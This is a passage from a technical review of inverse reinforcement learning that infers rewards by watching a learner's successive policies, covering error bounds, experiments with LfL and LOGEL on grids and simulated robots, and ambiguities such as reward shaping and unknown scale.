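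With several features, this effect can also change the ratios between the weights, because it shrinks the poorly determined combinations most. Ramponi and colleagues found no sign of a lasting bias in their grid task, but they normalised the weights, which would hide a uniform shrinkage.

Their conclusion that only more accurate gradients can remove the bias holds for their estimator, but the observer could use a different one. If the observer splits each policy's trajectories in half and estimates the Jacobian separately from each half, the two errors are independent. The observer can then replace Ĝ_t² with the product of the two estimates and use one of them in the numerator. With this change, the bias disappears as the number of updates grows, provided the observer knows the steps exactly and the errors are unrelated to them. The errors would be related to the steps if the learner had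 computed its gradient from the same trajectories. In that case, an observer who used the learner's formula could reproduce each step exactly, and ordinary LOGEL would have no bias.

An intermediate step in the proof of the bound separates the two sources of error more clearly. The random part is proportional to 1/√(nm), where nm is the total number of trajectories. The bias is proportional to 1/n, although the final theorem replaces this with the larger 1/√n. Dividing 1,000 trajectories among ten updates instead of one therefore leaves the random part about the same and makes the bias about ten times as large. For a fixed number of trajectories, ordinary LOGEL does best with a few updates that have many trajectories each, as long as those updates are enough to determine the weights.

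#### The smallest eigenvalue

Whether the observed updates are enough depends on λ. For a unit vector of weights v, the average of ‖G_t v‖² over the updates measures how strongly that combination of features affects the learner's steps. The smallest such average over all v is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of G_tᵀG_t, and λ is a lower bound on this eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is zero when the observed steps don't determine the weights uniquely, and when it is small, tiny errors can produce a large error in the estimated weights along the corresponding v.

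(Ramponi and colleagues define λ using the stacked Jacobians, whose smallest eigenvalue grows as rows are added. Their remark about a lasting bias makes sense only if λ refers to the average over updates.)

The learner with three arms and one parameter shows how much the choice of updates matters. When its first step took it from θ = 0 to θ = ln 2, two updates determined both unknown rewards. If that step had taken it only to θ = 0.03, the smallest eigenvalue, λ, would have been about 340 times smaller, and the bound, which is proportional to 1/λ, about 340 times larger. An error in the measured steps would be magnified by only the square root of that, or about 18. Late updates that nearly repeat one another have the same problem, because averaging many similar Jacobians doesn't raise the smallest eigenvalue.

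The proof also rearranges the stacked Jacobians into a matrix with kq columns, which can't multiply a vector of only q weights. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for calculating a sample size.

#### When the observer must also estimate the policies

The second theorem covers a single update with a known step size of 1, where the observer estimates both policies from trajectories. It assumes a Gaussian policy, in which the average action is a linear function of the state's features and the learner adds random noise of fixed size. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most of order

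‖w − ŵ‖ ≤ [(M + M_S² M_R)/σ_min(G)] · √(ln(2/δ)/(nρ)).

M again comes from estimating the Jacobian. M_S and M_R bound the state features and the reward features, and their product appears because the observer computes the Jacobian at a cloned policy instead of the true one. σ_min(G), the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, has the same role as λ did before. With only one update, σ_min(G) is zero if the reward has more features than the policy has parameters.

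The remaining quantity, ρ, measures how varied the recorded states are. If the learner visits only states with similar features, ρ is small and the observer can't tell which policy parameter produced the actions. The observer estimates that parameter before inferring the reward.

The formula leaves out some large constants. One step of the proof contains the factor T/(1 − γ), where T is the length of a run. For runs of 20 steps and γ = 0.96, this is 500. A smaller step size would also increase the error, since the observer divides the measured change in parameters by η. With η = 0.01, this division would multiply the cloning error by 100.

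### Data from a converged soft-optimal policy

An observer who sees only the converged policy doesn't have to measure small changes between policies. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer with a single record of N consecutive states and actions from a soft-optimal learner. The observer knows γ and α, fits a policy by maximum likelihood, and uses α times the logarithm of that policy as a first estimate of the reward.

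The policy determines the reward only up to shaping, so a theorem about errors has to specify which member of the reward class the observer is trying to find. Belomestny and colleagues choose the one with the smallest mean square over the learner's visits. In the two-state task with α = 1, this reward is −0.45 for staying in X, −0.26 for switching in X, 0.36 for staying in Y and −0.83 for switching in Y. As before, these values give the correct I_X and I_Y but are not the true rewards.

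If the family of candidate policies includes the true one, the mean squared error is of order

α² C L² τ/N,

apart from a further logarithm. C measures the complexity of the family, much like a count of its parameters. τ is the mixing time, which describes how many steps the learner takes to forget where it started, so the record is worth about N/τ independent observations. L is 2 + ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability that any candidate policy gives to any action. If the family doesn't contain the true policy, an additional error remains however long the record is.

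Rare actions seem to have a surprisingly mild effect. Lowering p_min from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent multiplies L² by about 3, whereas the log-odds variance rises by a factor of about 100. The increases differ because Belomestny and colleagues weight the error for each action by how often the learner takes it, so a mistake about a rare action hardly counts. With two actions, the weighted squared error in ln π is about 1/n for any p, because the weighting introduces a factor of p(1 − p), which cancels the same factor in the denominator of the log-odds variance.

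States that can vary continuously need more data. If the states are points in a d-dimensional cube and the learner's action values are smooth to degree β, the mean squared error is roughly proportional to

(α²Aτ/N)^(2β/(d+2β)).

For β = 2, halving the root-mean-square error takes 8 times as many records in two dimensions and 128 times as many in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N, α and the number of actions A, for rewards whose shaping term is fixed in advance. To prove it, they assume that every action can lead to any part of the state space.

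Under these guarantees, the observer can compute the chosen reward exactly from the fitted policy, but needs the true transition probabilities and the learner's long-run visit frequencies to do so. Approximating the transitions adds an error proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.5 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

#### Linear rewards and complete demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider n complete demonstrations of a task with a deadline, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. They assume that any change in the weights would change the soft-optimal behaviour, so no combination of the features can be a shaping reward. Once n is large enough, the squared error of their estimate is of order 1/n. If the transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class fits the learner, this error is of order αd/n.

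Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the order αd/n in the deterministic case, even if the observer already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood. When transitions are random, their method may need more data, and they leave open whether a computationally practical method could achieve the best possible rate.

Their guarantee doesn't require the learner to visit every state often. If the same features appear in many states, records from familiar states also help determine the reward in unfamiliar ones. This depends on the reward being linear, so the coverage problem remains for a reward with a separate number for each state and action.

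This result also uses an error measure that counts errors less when they concern preferences the behaviour barely reveals. It multiplies the squared error in each direction by the curvature of the fitting problem, which is small where changing the weights hardly changes the behaviour. For the two-option choice, with D as the only weight, the curvature is p(1 − p)/α and the variance of the estimated D is α²/(n p(1 − p)). Their product is α/n, which agrees with the theorem. An observer who wants D itself still faces the full variance, and so needs many more demonstrations when the policy is nearly deterministic. The number of demonstrations needed before the guarantee applies also rises as the smallest curvature falls.

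"Fast rates" in the title of their paper refers to squared error. A squared error of order 1/n corresponds to an ordinary error of order 1/√n, so halving the ordinary error still takes four times as much data. LOGEL's bounds are for ordinary error and also fall as 1/√n.

### When the observer must learn the transitions

Estimating the feasible reward set of a hard-optimal policy raises a different difficulty. Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound for an observer who already knows the expert's policy but not the transition probabilities. The observer can choose any state and action and sample what happens next. For a task with H steps and transitions that don't change over time, there are cases in which the expected number of samples is at least

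(1/512) · (H²SA/ε²) · [½ ln(1/δ) + S/5].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set must be within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa. If the transition probabilities can differ at every step, the lower bound grows with H³ instead of H².

One of the hard cases in the proof shows why the observer needs so much data. The expert always takes the same action, which leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. One of the other actions is slightly more likely to lead to the good state, and the observer has to find out which one, because the expert's choice is optimal only if the reward makes up for that difference. More demonstrations wouldn't help, since the expert never takes that action.

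Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state and action equally often matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 700,000 samples, while the upper bound for their algorithm is about 155 billion. The formulas show how difficulty grows with task size, but they don't predict how many samples a particular problem needs.

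*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an earlier lower bound of order S ln S for the case where the observer estimates the transitions from trajectories. As Metelli and colleagues point out, that bound is for picking out one reward from a finite set, so the two lower bounds apply to different tasks.

An observer of a learner usually can't choose which states to sample. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports, from earlier work, an upper bound of order H⁴S²C*/ε² on the data needed with fixed records, where C* is larger when the records cover the relevant states and actions poorly. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes another approach to fixed records, which estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set.

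All these data requirements depend on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows the transition probabilities and knows that the hard-optimal policy is deterministic, one visit to each state reveals the whole policy and therefore the exact feasible set. This takes far fewer records than estimating log-odds, but the observer learns only inequalities.

### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison between watching a learner and seeing only its final policy must use the same reward class, total number of records and measure of error. Both observers must also know the same things about the transitions, the temperature and the learner's starting policy. None of the theorems above compares the two this way. LOGEL's bounds, for instance, count n trajectories per policy, so an observer who sees m updates needs (m + 1)n trajectories in total if every policy has to be estimated.

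In the closest result, Poiani and colleagues find that observing worse policies of known quality alongside an optimal one makes the feasible set smaller but statistically harder to estimate. With an optimal policy, the observer only has to know which actions it takes. With a worse policy, the observer also has to know how often it takes each action, because the limits it places on the reward depend on those frequencies. The smaller set narrows down the reward further, so needing more data to estimate it doesn't show that worse policies are a poor source of data.

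A direct comparison is possible in the two-state task. Suppose one observer sees n visits to each state under the policy after the first soft update, and another sees n visits to each state under the converged policy. Both know P, γ and α, and the first also knows that the learner started with a fair coin. They are estimating the same two quantities, I_X and I_Y, so the variances are comparable:

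| Temperature α | I_X, first update | I_X, converged policy | I_Y, first update | I_Y, converged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6/n | 10.6/n | 14.0/n | 10.3/n |
| 0.25 | 3.1/n | 2.0/n | 21/n | 24/n |
| 0.1 | 670/n | 6.0/n | 6,000/n | 33,000/n |

At α = 0.1, the policy after the first update and the converged policy both rarely leave Y, but the converged policy leaves about 12 times less often, so it is the worse source of data for I_Y. It is a much better source for I_X. The first update reflects action values computed as if the learner would keep choosing between its actions in Y with equal probability, so the observer can't work out I_X without also estimating how bad it is to leave Y. Once the learner has converged, it almost always stays in Y, and the observer can infer I_X almost entirely from its choices in X.

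The first observer does worse if the starting policy is also unknown. At α = 1, dividing N records per state equally between the two policies gives variances of about 22/N for I_X and 29/N for I_Y. Taking only 15 per cent of the records from the starting policy lowers them to 15/N and 19/N, but the variances from the converged policy are still lower, at 10.6/N and 10.3/N.

When a gradient learner has no entropy bonus, an observer can infer the size of the reward only from the earlier policies, and recording the final policy more times doesn't make up for missing them. The observer also depends on the learner continuing to try the worse option, as with bandit learners, where the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pulls.

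An observer with records of several policies can use more than one. In the two-state task at α = 0.1, the observer could take I_X from the converged policy and I_Y mainly from the first update.

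## How well has reward inference from observed learners worked in experiments?

Some researchers compare the inferred reward with the true one, while others train a new agent on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns. The second test is easier to pass because many wrong rewards still lead to a good policy. For example, in the two-state task, an agent trained on the pair (1000, −501) would act just as well as one trained on the true pair (1, −2). The main experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use small grids and simulated robots.

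### Getting from records to a reward

Jacq and colleagues proved that one exact soft update identifies the reward up to shaping. They also built an algorithm, later called LfL ("learning from a learner"), for an observer who has only a batch of states and actions from each policy.

The observer first estimates each policy by finding the action probabilities that make its batch most likely. An extra term keeps the estimates from becoming too deterministic, since the logarithm of a probability near zero would swamp everything else. (The printed formula gives this term the wrong sign.)

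The observer then needs the divergence KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}) in each state. It trains a function ρ_k(s) to predict the log-ratio ln π_k(a|s) − ln π_{k+1}(a|s) for the actions the learner took under π_k. Because ρ_k takes only the state as input, its best prediction is the average log-ratio in that state, which is the divergence.

Together, these estimates give a target for each update,

r̄_k(s,a,s') = α ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + αγρ_k(s'),

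where s' is the next state in the record. Because the records supply s', the observer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Each target contains its own unknown shaping term, so the observer looks for a single reward r, and a separate shaping function f_k for each update, that minimise

Σ [r̄_k(s,a,s') − r(s,a) − f_k(s) + γf_k(s')]²

over all the records.

In large tasks, this fit often got stuck on rewards that didn't generalise to unfamiliar states. Jacq and colleagues therefore start r at the logarithm of a policy cloned from the learner's last batch. If the learner has converged, this starting point is a correct reward, up to shaping and scale. The fit then adjusts it to explain the earlier updates too.

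### Tests in a small grid

The first test used exact policies in a deterministic grid, with γ = 0.96 and α = 0.3. The learner's uniform starting policy scored −19.7, and one soft update raised the score to 0.72. The observer used these two policies to recover a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. When the observer also assumed that the reward depended only on the state, the recovered values matched the true ones up to a small constant. The theorem guarantees the highest possible score, so this test mainly confirms that the calculation works.

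The next test replaced the exact policies with 1,000 state-action pairs from each one. The observer assumed soft policy iteration with a temperature of 0.7 throughout, although only one of the four learners used that rule and the true temperature was 0.3. The scores are averages over ten runs:

| How the learner updates | Observer's score | Learner's score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
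| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Even when the learner used the assumed rule, the observer scored a point below 5.68. Sampling error probably explains most of this gap. The wrong temperature may have contributed, because the score includes an entropy bonus at the true temperature.

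The Q-learner corrects a table of action values after each experience, so its policy never reflects the exact action values of the policy before it. Jacq and colleagues say that the observer matches or beats every learner, but here its average was lower than the Q-learner's. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, the gap of 0.34 is about one standard error, which is too small to show which of them did better.

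The last row is less impressive than it looks, even though its learner followed no learning rule. Jacq and colleagues generated the learner's policies by mixing the uniform policy with increasing proportions of the optimal one. Any such mixture ranks the actions in each state as the optimal policy does, so an observer with enough records could find the best action in each state from a single batch, without comparing policies. The learner scored badly only because it still acted partly at random.

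### Tests on simulated robots

Jacq and colleagues then tried four standard control tasks: an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a four-legged walker (Ant). The learner trained with proximal policy optimisation, which is neither soft policy iteration nor a plain gradient step. The observer saw one of the learner's 32 parallel streams of experience, which gave it 2,048 state-action pairs per policy.

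The observer saw only part of training. It saw updates 10 to 20 in Reacher and 30 to 40 in HalfCheetah. In Hopper and Ant it saw every fifth update from 10 to 30, so each change it inverted combined five of the learner's updates.

After inferring a reward, the observer trained on it for 30 updates, starting from a clone of the learner's last policy. Scores are based on the true reward and scaled so that the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. A score of 1.5 means the observer improved on the last policy by half as much as the learner improved during observation.

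| Task | LfL | AIRL | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1.54 ± 0.11 | – | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.40 ± 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Ant | 1.53 ± 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Hopper | −0.99 ± 0.78 | – | 0.99 |

On Hopper, the observer performed worse than the learner's first policy, by about as much as the learner's last policy improved on it. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent falls early in training made the observer treat lying on the ground as rewarding, but they didn't test this.

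The last two columns give results for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), two standard methods that learn from experts. These numbers aren't comparable with the LfL column. Jacq and colleagues copied them from other papers, where 1 is the score of a near-optimal expert demonstrator, whereas in the LfL column 1 is the score of a learner they stopped early. An imitator that scores 0.99 on Reacher could therefore earn more reward than an observer that scores 1.54. The amount of data also differed, with 50 trajectories for AIRL and at least four for DAC. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores differ and that imitation methods aren't designed to beat the demonstrator. A direct comparison would have run AIRL or DAC on the same unfinished learner.

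The observer also had more training than the learner. In Reacher, the learner had taken about 1.3 million steps by its last observed policy, and the observer then trained for about 2 million more. The learner would probably have improved too if it had trained for that much longer on the true reward. Still, the scores show that the inferred rewards were useful for training in three of the four tasks, since a poor reward would have made the cloned policy worse, as it did on Hopper.

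These results don't show that the observer learned anything from the updates. In the two-state task, suppose an observer sees only the policy after the first soft update, takes its logarithm as the reward, and trains an agent on that reward without an entropy bonus. Calculation shows that the agent learns the best policy, which is to switch in X and stay in Y, and earns 1 when it starts in X, whereas the learner earned 0.49. The learner already preferred the better action in each state, and the training made that weak preference firm. In the robot tests, LfL also starts with the logarithm of a policy as its reward, and Jacq and colleagues report no score for an agent trained on that initial reward alone.

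### Gradient-based inference on similar tasks

Ramponi and colleagues compared LfL with their own method, LOGEL, on their grid with five areas, where the observer had to estimate the learner's policies from trajectories. Their four learners used Q-learning, soft policy iteration, soft value iteration and G(PO)MDP, a less noisy version of REINFORCE.

LOGEL recovered the reward weights for all four learners, although only the G(PO)MDP learner followed the gradient. LfL failed on the G(PO)MDP learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for the learners that used Q-learning and soft value iteration. In this test, LOGEL, which assumes gradient steps, was more robust to a wrong model of the learner than LfL, which assumes soft updates.

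LOGEL may have succeeded partly because it had only three numbers to find, leaving aside the five weights' overall size and the constant shift that no exact step can reveal. Many kinds of update that move a policy towards higher return could roughly determine three numbers. The result gives less reason to expect the same tolerance of different updates in a task with hundreds of unknown rewards.

Ramponi and colleagues ran their robot tests on Reacher and Hopper, again with a learner that trained by proximal policy optimisation. The observer saw the last 10 of 20 updates because the earlier ones were too noisy. It then started from the learner's initial policy and trained on the inferred reward, which is fairer than starting from a clone of the learner's last policy. Over ten runs, LOGEL found a good reward in both tasks, although training with its reward was slower in Reacher. LfL failed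 on Hopper again.

The two methods didn't face the same problem, though. LfL had to fit a neural network, while LOGEL had only two features for Hopper, the distance the robot had just moved and the squared size of its action. Rescaling both weights together doesn't change which policy is best, so LOGEL only had to find the weights' signs and the ratio of their sizes. Its reward also had no term for the robot's posture, so it could not directly reward lying on the ground, the error Jacq and colleagues suspected in LfL. The experiment shows that suitable features can make the task much easier, but not how much of LOGEL's advantage came from its model of the learner.

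### A learner that changes after every run

Sivakumar and colleagues tested their method, which clones one policy from each bundle of runs, on a learner that crosses a 7 × 7 grid from the top left to the bottom right. The learner receives a reward of 20 at the bottom right, and every other square carries a penalty of between 2 and 5. It trained for 5,000 runs of 15 steps each, which the observer grouped into 333 bundles of 15 runs.

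They normalised the inferred and true rewards and compared them on a colour map. The inferred reward picked out the goal and the squares along the best path. Across ten training runs of the reward network, its estimates varied least for the squares the learner had visited most, and varied most in corners the learner rarely reached, such as the bottom left.

They also trained new policies on the inferred reward. When the cloned network had the same structure as the learner's, the new policy scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. Clones with 8 or 24 hidden units instead of 16 led to equally good scores, but one with 32 units led to a score of only 46.9, and clones with three and five layers led to scores of 52.2 and 54.9. A bad guess about the learner's architecture can therefore lower the new policy's score considerably.

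The best scores may have been close to the maximum possible. The shortest route takes 12 moves, of which 11 cost at least 2 each. If the learner collects 20 for each of the four remaining steps, including its arrival, no run can score more than 58. If the best scores were near this limit, the test could identify a bad reward but couldn't distinguish a good one from a perfect one.

The learner also fitted the method's assumptions about its update rule and step size. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't compare their method with LfL or LOGEL. (They describe the LOGEL experiments as relying on known policy parameters, but that is true only of the first one.)

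### Several learners at once

Caliskan and colleagues tested their multi-agent version of LfL on a 3 × 3 grid, where two agents started at the top left and tried to reach the bottom right. In one setup, both agents' rewards also favored keeping away from each other. In the other, one agent's reward favored staying close and the other's favored distance. Both agents learned by soft policy iteration for ten rounds, and each observed the other's actions but not its rewards.

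This experiment measured reward recovery directly, as the correlation between inferred and true rewards. The correlation averaged 0.54 when the agents had the same kind of reward and 0.44 when they had different kinds. Rank correlations were similar, at 0.52 and 0.47.

Caliskan and colleagues call these correlations high, but their baseline correlations were not much lower. For the baseline, they compared each inferred reward with the other type of true reward, which the agent was not pursuing. This gave correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, whereas the correct pairings gave 0.47 and 0.55. The method did distinguish between the two types, but much of the agreement comes from what they have in common, since both favour squares near the goal.

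Correlation is also a poor measure for a reward that the observer can recover only up to shaping. It doesn't change when the reward is multiplied by a positive factor or a constant is added, but it can change under other kinds of shaping. In the two-state task, exactly inverting the first update recovers the reward perfectly up to shaping, yet the calculated correlation between the four recovered rewards and the true ones is only 0.68. For the shaped reward that gives zero for staying and 1 and −2 for switching, the calculated correlation is 0.13. A correlation near 0.5 could therefore reflect serious errors, harmless shaping or some of each.

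#### Predicting the next update

An observer can also judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts the next update, a test that shaping doesn't affect. Caliskan and colleagues prove that a small error in the reward leads to a limited error in the prediction. A short calculation shows how large that error can be. Suppose each estimated reward is within δ of some shaped version of the true one. Rewards add up along a run, so the action values can be off by δ/(1 − γ). The predicted log-probabilities can then be off by up to

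2δ/(α(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.5 and α = 1, this is 4δ. For γ = 0.96 and α = 0.3, the values Jacq and colleagues used in their grid, it is about 167δ, so an error of 0.01 in the rewards could shift a log-probability by as much as 1.67. Their bound in the opposite direction is much tighter. With the same γ and α, an error of δ in the log-probabilities implies an error of at most 0.59δ in the reward, apart from shaping.

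Accurate predictions are good evidence for an inferred reward, but even a fairly accurate reward may predict badly when the learner looks far ahead. Caliskan and colleagues report correlations but no test of the predictions. Such a test would have suited their setting, because a self-driving car needs to predict what another car will do and has little use for that car's exact rewards.

### More updates or just more data?

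To find out whether the updates themselves help, an experiment has to hold the number of records fixed while the number of policies changes.

The LfL grid tests don't isolate the effect of the number of updates. That number ranged from 3 to 50, but each learner used a different algorithm, and every update added another 1,000 records. The observer did worst with the Q-learner, for which it had the most updates and the most data.

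Sivakumar and colleagues repeated their inference with only the first 50 of the 333 bundles and found that the reward's general shape was already emerging, which shows that the observer doesn't have to wait for the learner to finish. But the shorter record had fewer updates, less data and no late policies, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these three differences. In the two-agent grid, Caliskan and colleagues found that the inferred rewards improved quickly at first and then more slowly as learning went on, but there too the amount of data grew with the number of updates.

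Ramponi and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of more updates from the effect of more data. In their first grid experiment, the observer knew the learner's policy parameters and had to estimate only how the feature expectations responded to them. One series of runs used a single update with 5 to 50 trajectories, and another used 2 to 10 updates with 5 trajectories each. Both series include totals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 trajectories, so if the trajectories were equally long, comparing the errors at each total would show whether spreading the same amount of data over more updates reduces error.

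They plotted the two series separately and did not make that comparison. They concluded that one update is enough when the observer has plenty of trajectories, and that several updates can compensate for a noisy estimate from each. Their analysis of LOGEL suggests that, for the same total, more updates would increase the bias and leave the random error similar. Every run in both series used at least one update, so even a matched comparison would not cover an observer who sees only the final policy.

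In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with several imperfect demonstrators, assuming that the observer knows a limit on how far each one falls short of the best return. They report that their method outperformed existing ones in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. The demonstrators aren't successive versions of one learner, but a learner's policies could serve as demonstrators if the observer knew such a limit for each.

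Their theory treats each demonstrator's behaviour as exactly known, so more records of the same policy would rule out no further rewards. A new demonstrator is certain to rule out some if it spends enough time on state-action pairs that the others never visited. For rewards that are never negative and sum to 1, this is guaranteed when the share of time it spends on those pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered, exceeds its allowed shortfall. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 10 per cent of its time elsewhere, its allowed shortfall must be below 0.005.

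Two easy controls would help answer the question for observers of a single learner. One is to train an agent on LfL's initial reward, before it is fitted to any updates, and see how much the fitting adds to the score. The other is to give the same observer a fixed number of records, either all from the last policy or from several successive policies, and compare the errors in quantities that shaping can't alter.

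## Which ambiguities survive, and what would remove them?

Three ambiguities remain no matter how many exact updates an observer sees in one environment: potential shaping, the scale of the reward if the temperature or step size is unknown, and the rewards in states the learner never visits. Whether these ambiguities cause problems depends on how the observer plans to use the reward.

### How a shaped reward can mislead

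Shaping doesn't change which policy is best as long as the task stays the same. Suppose the task changes so that the two actions in X swap effects, with "stay" now leading to Y and "switch" keeping the agent in X. The rewards remain attached to the actions. Under the true reward, the best plan from X is still to go to Y and remain there, which earns 1.

Now give an agent the reward that the observer recovered from the first soft update, and let it maximise that reward without an entropy bonus. It has two sensible plans:

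Looping in X: −0.484/(1 − 0.5) = −0.968

Moving to Y and staying: −0.822 + 0.5 × (−0.160)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.982

The agent loops in X forever and earns 0 of the true reward instead of 1. (This example, its variations and the other figures for the two-state task below are calculations.)

The shaping term depends on the old next states. After the exchange, the agent lands in different states, so the terms no longer cancel along a run. For a general shaping function f, moving to Y has an apparent advantage over looping of 1 − 1.5[f(X) − f(Y)], so the agent wrongly loops whenever f(X) exceeds f(Y) by more than 2/3. The difference is 0.676 for the reward from the first update, just above the threshold, and 2 for the shaped reward that gives zero for staying. The observer can't determine from the learner's behaviour in the old task whether a recovered reward is above or below the threshold.

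Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first perfectly can take any expected value in the second. In the exchanged task, for instance, nothing would constrain the reward for reaching Y by choosing "stay", because the learner has never done so. With rewards of the form r(s,a), the observer is missing only one number per state, but the example shows that even this gap can matter when the transitions change.

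### Which uses tolerate which ambiguities

Skalse and colleagues place sources of data and uses of a reward in a single ordering. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data in the first also produce the same data in the second. A source is sufficient for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data in that source lead to the same result in that use.

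For a fixed environment, action values are near the top of this ordering, soft-optimal policies are below them, and the behaviour of hard-optimal agents is near the bottom. Finding an optimal policy is therefore one of the least demanding uses, and almost every source is enough for it. Error-free comparisons between runs are an exception, because when transitions are random, the best policy can depend on the sizes of the differences in return as well as their order.

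In this ordering, a sequence of exact soft updates ranks the same as the converged policy. A sequence of exact gradient steps without an entropy bonus ranks above the hard-optimal policy it leads to.

The table shows the same test applied to four uses of an inferred reward. "Unreachable" means unreachable from the learner's starting states in the original task.

| Use | Shaping | Unknown scale | Unknown rewards in unreachable states |
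|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the same task | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Finding the best policy after adding a known charge | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Deciding which of two reachable starting states is better | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Finding the best policy after the transitions change | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful if the agent can now get there |

For the second row, suppose the agent in the original two-state task incurs a penalty of 0.5 each time it moves from X to Y. Moving is still worthwhile, because I_X, the gain from moving to Y and staying there, is 1. But an observer who assumed a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 would have inferred a gain of 0.1 and would advise against moving.

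For the third row, Y is the better place to start under the true reward, with a best return of 2 compared with 1 from X. The shaped reward with zeros for staying reverses the order, giving 0 from Y and 1 from X.

An observer who sees only the runs of a hard-optimal agent also lacks information about states the agent could reach but avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can vary greatly, as long as they don't make entering worthwhile. An earlier, less optimal version of the same learner may have visited those states.

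#### Choosing cautiously among the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticize Skalse and colleagues' approach because its yes-or-no test doesn't show how bad the ambiguity is and is hard to carry out except in simple cases. They also point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the class and treat it as the true one.

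Their alternative is to consider every candidate reward at once. For each decision the observer could make, they find the largest loss it could cause under any reward in the class, then choose the decision with the smallest such loss. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use.

In the exchanged task, the worst-case loss is unlimited because f can be arbitrarily large. But if the observer knows that every reward lies between −1 and 1, then f(X) − f(Y) must lie between −1 and 4/3. The agent could then lose at most 1 by moving to Y instead of looping, and up to 2.5 by looping instead of moving. If it has to commit to one plan, the cautious choice is to move, which is also the right one. If it can randomise between the two plans, it can reduce the worst-case loss to about 0.71 by choosing to move with probability 5/7.

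Lazzati and Metelli assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the two-state task, that assumption would identify the true reward, because no other member of its class has all four values in that range. The assumption is enough only because the true values are at the ends of the range.

### Assuming more about the reward

A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. If so, a soft-optimal learner prefers one action to another only because of where they lead, and its log-odds satisfy

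α[ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s)] = γ(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,b])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some function V solves all these equations. The observer can then identify the reward up to a constant exactly when no other kind of function escapes the learner's influence. In other words, if a function has the same expected next value for every action in every state, it must be a constant.

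When transitions are deterministic, this condition requires all the states to be linked. Two states are linked if the learner can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Fu and colleagues gave a similar condition in 2018, but Cao and colleagues object that it leaves the role of the actions unclear and fails on some readings.

The two-state task meets the condition because X and Y can both be reached from X in one step. If the reward were 1 for every step that begins in Y, whatever the action, the observer could recover it up to a constant. An agent trained on the recovered reward would also choose correctly in the exchanged task. The chessboard fails the condition because every move leads to a square of the other colour. The squares reachable in one move from any given square therefore all have the same colour, so no black square is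 linked to a white one.

The equations show that the true reward in the running example depends on the action, because they give two different values for V(Y) − V(X). The converged learner's choices in X imply a difference of 0.70, while its choices in Y imply 2.70. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise in such cases, which here gives 1.70. The resulting reward is 1.5 higher in Y than in X and subtracts 0.5 for "switch" in either state. It differs from the true reward but would lead an agent to Y in the exchanged task.

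#### Deadlines and simplicity

A deadline can replace an assumption about states if the reward doesn't change over time. Kuno Kim and colleagues proved this for deterministic tasks in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. In a deterministic task, if the learner can wait in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps identifies the reward up to a constant. In the two-state task, d is 1, which is why two steps were enough in the earlier example.

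If the learner can't wait anywhere, two round trips from the starting state also suffice, provided their lengths have no common factor greater than 1 and the deadline is long enough. On the chessboard, every round trip takes an even number of moves, so no deadline is long enough.

Another option is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab and colleagues, who allow the reward to vary over time, look for one that changes as rarely as possible, or one built from as few features as possible. A cruder rule would be to choose the reward with the most zeros. In the two-state task, that rule finds the true reward exactly, including the constant, because no other member of the class has three zeros. But a learner whose true reward was 1 for moving into Y, −2 for moving out of it and 0 for staying would behave identically, so the rule would return the same answer, which would be wrong for that learner.

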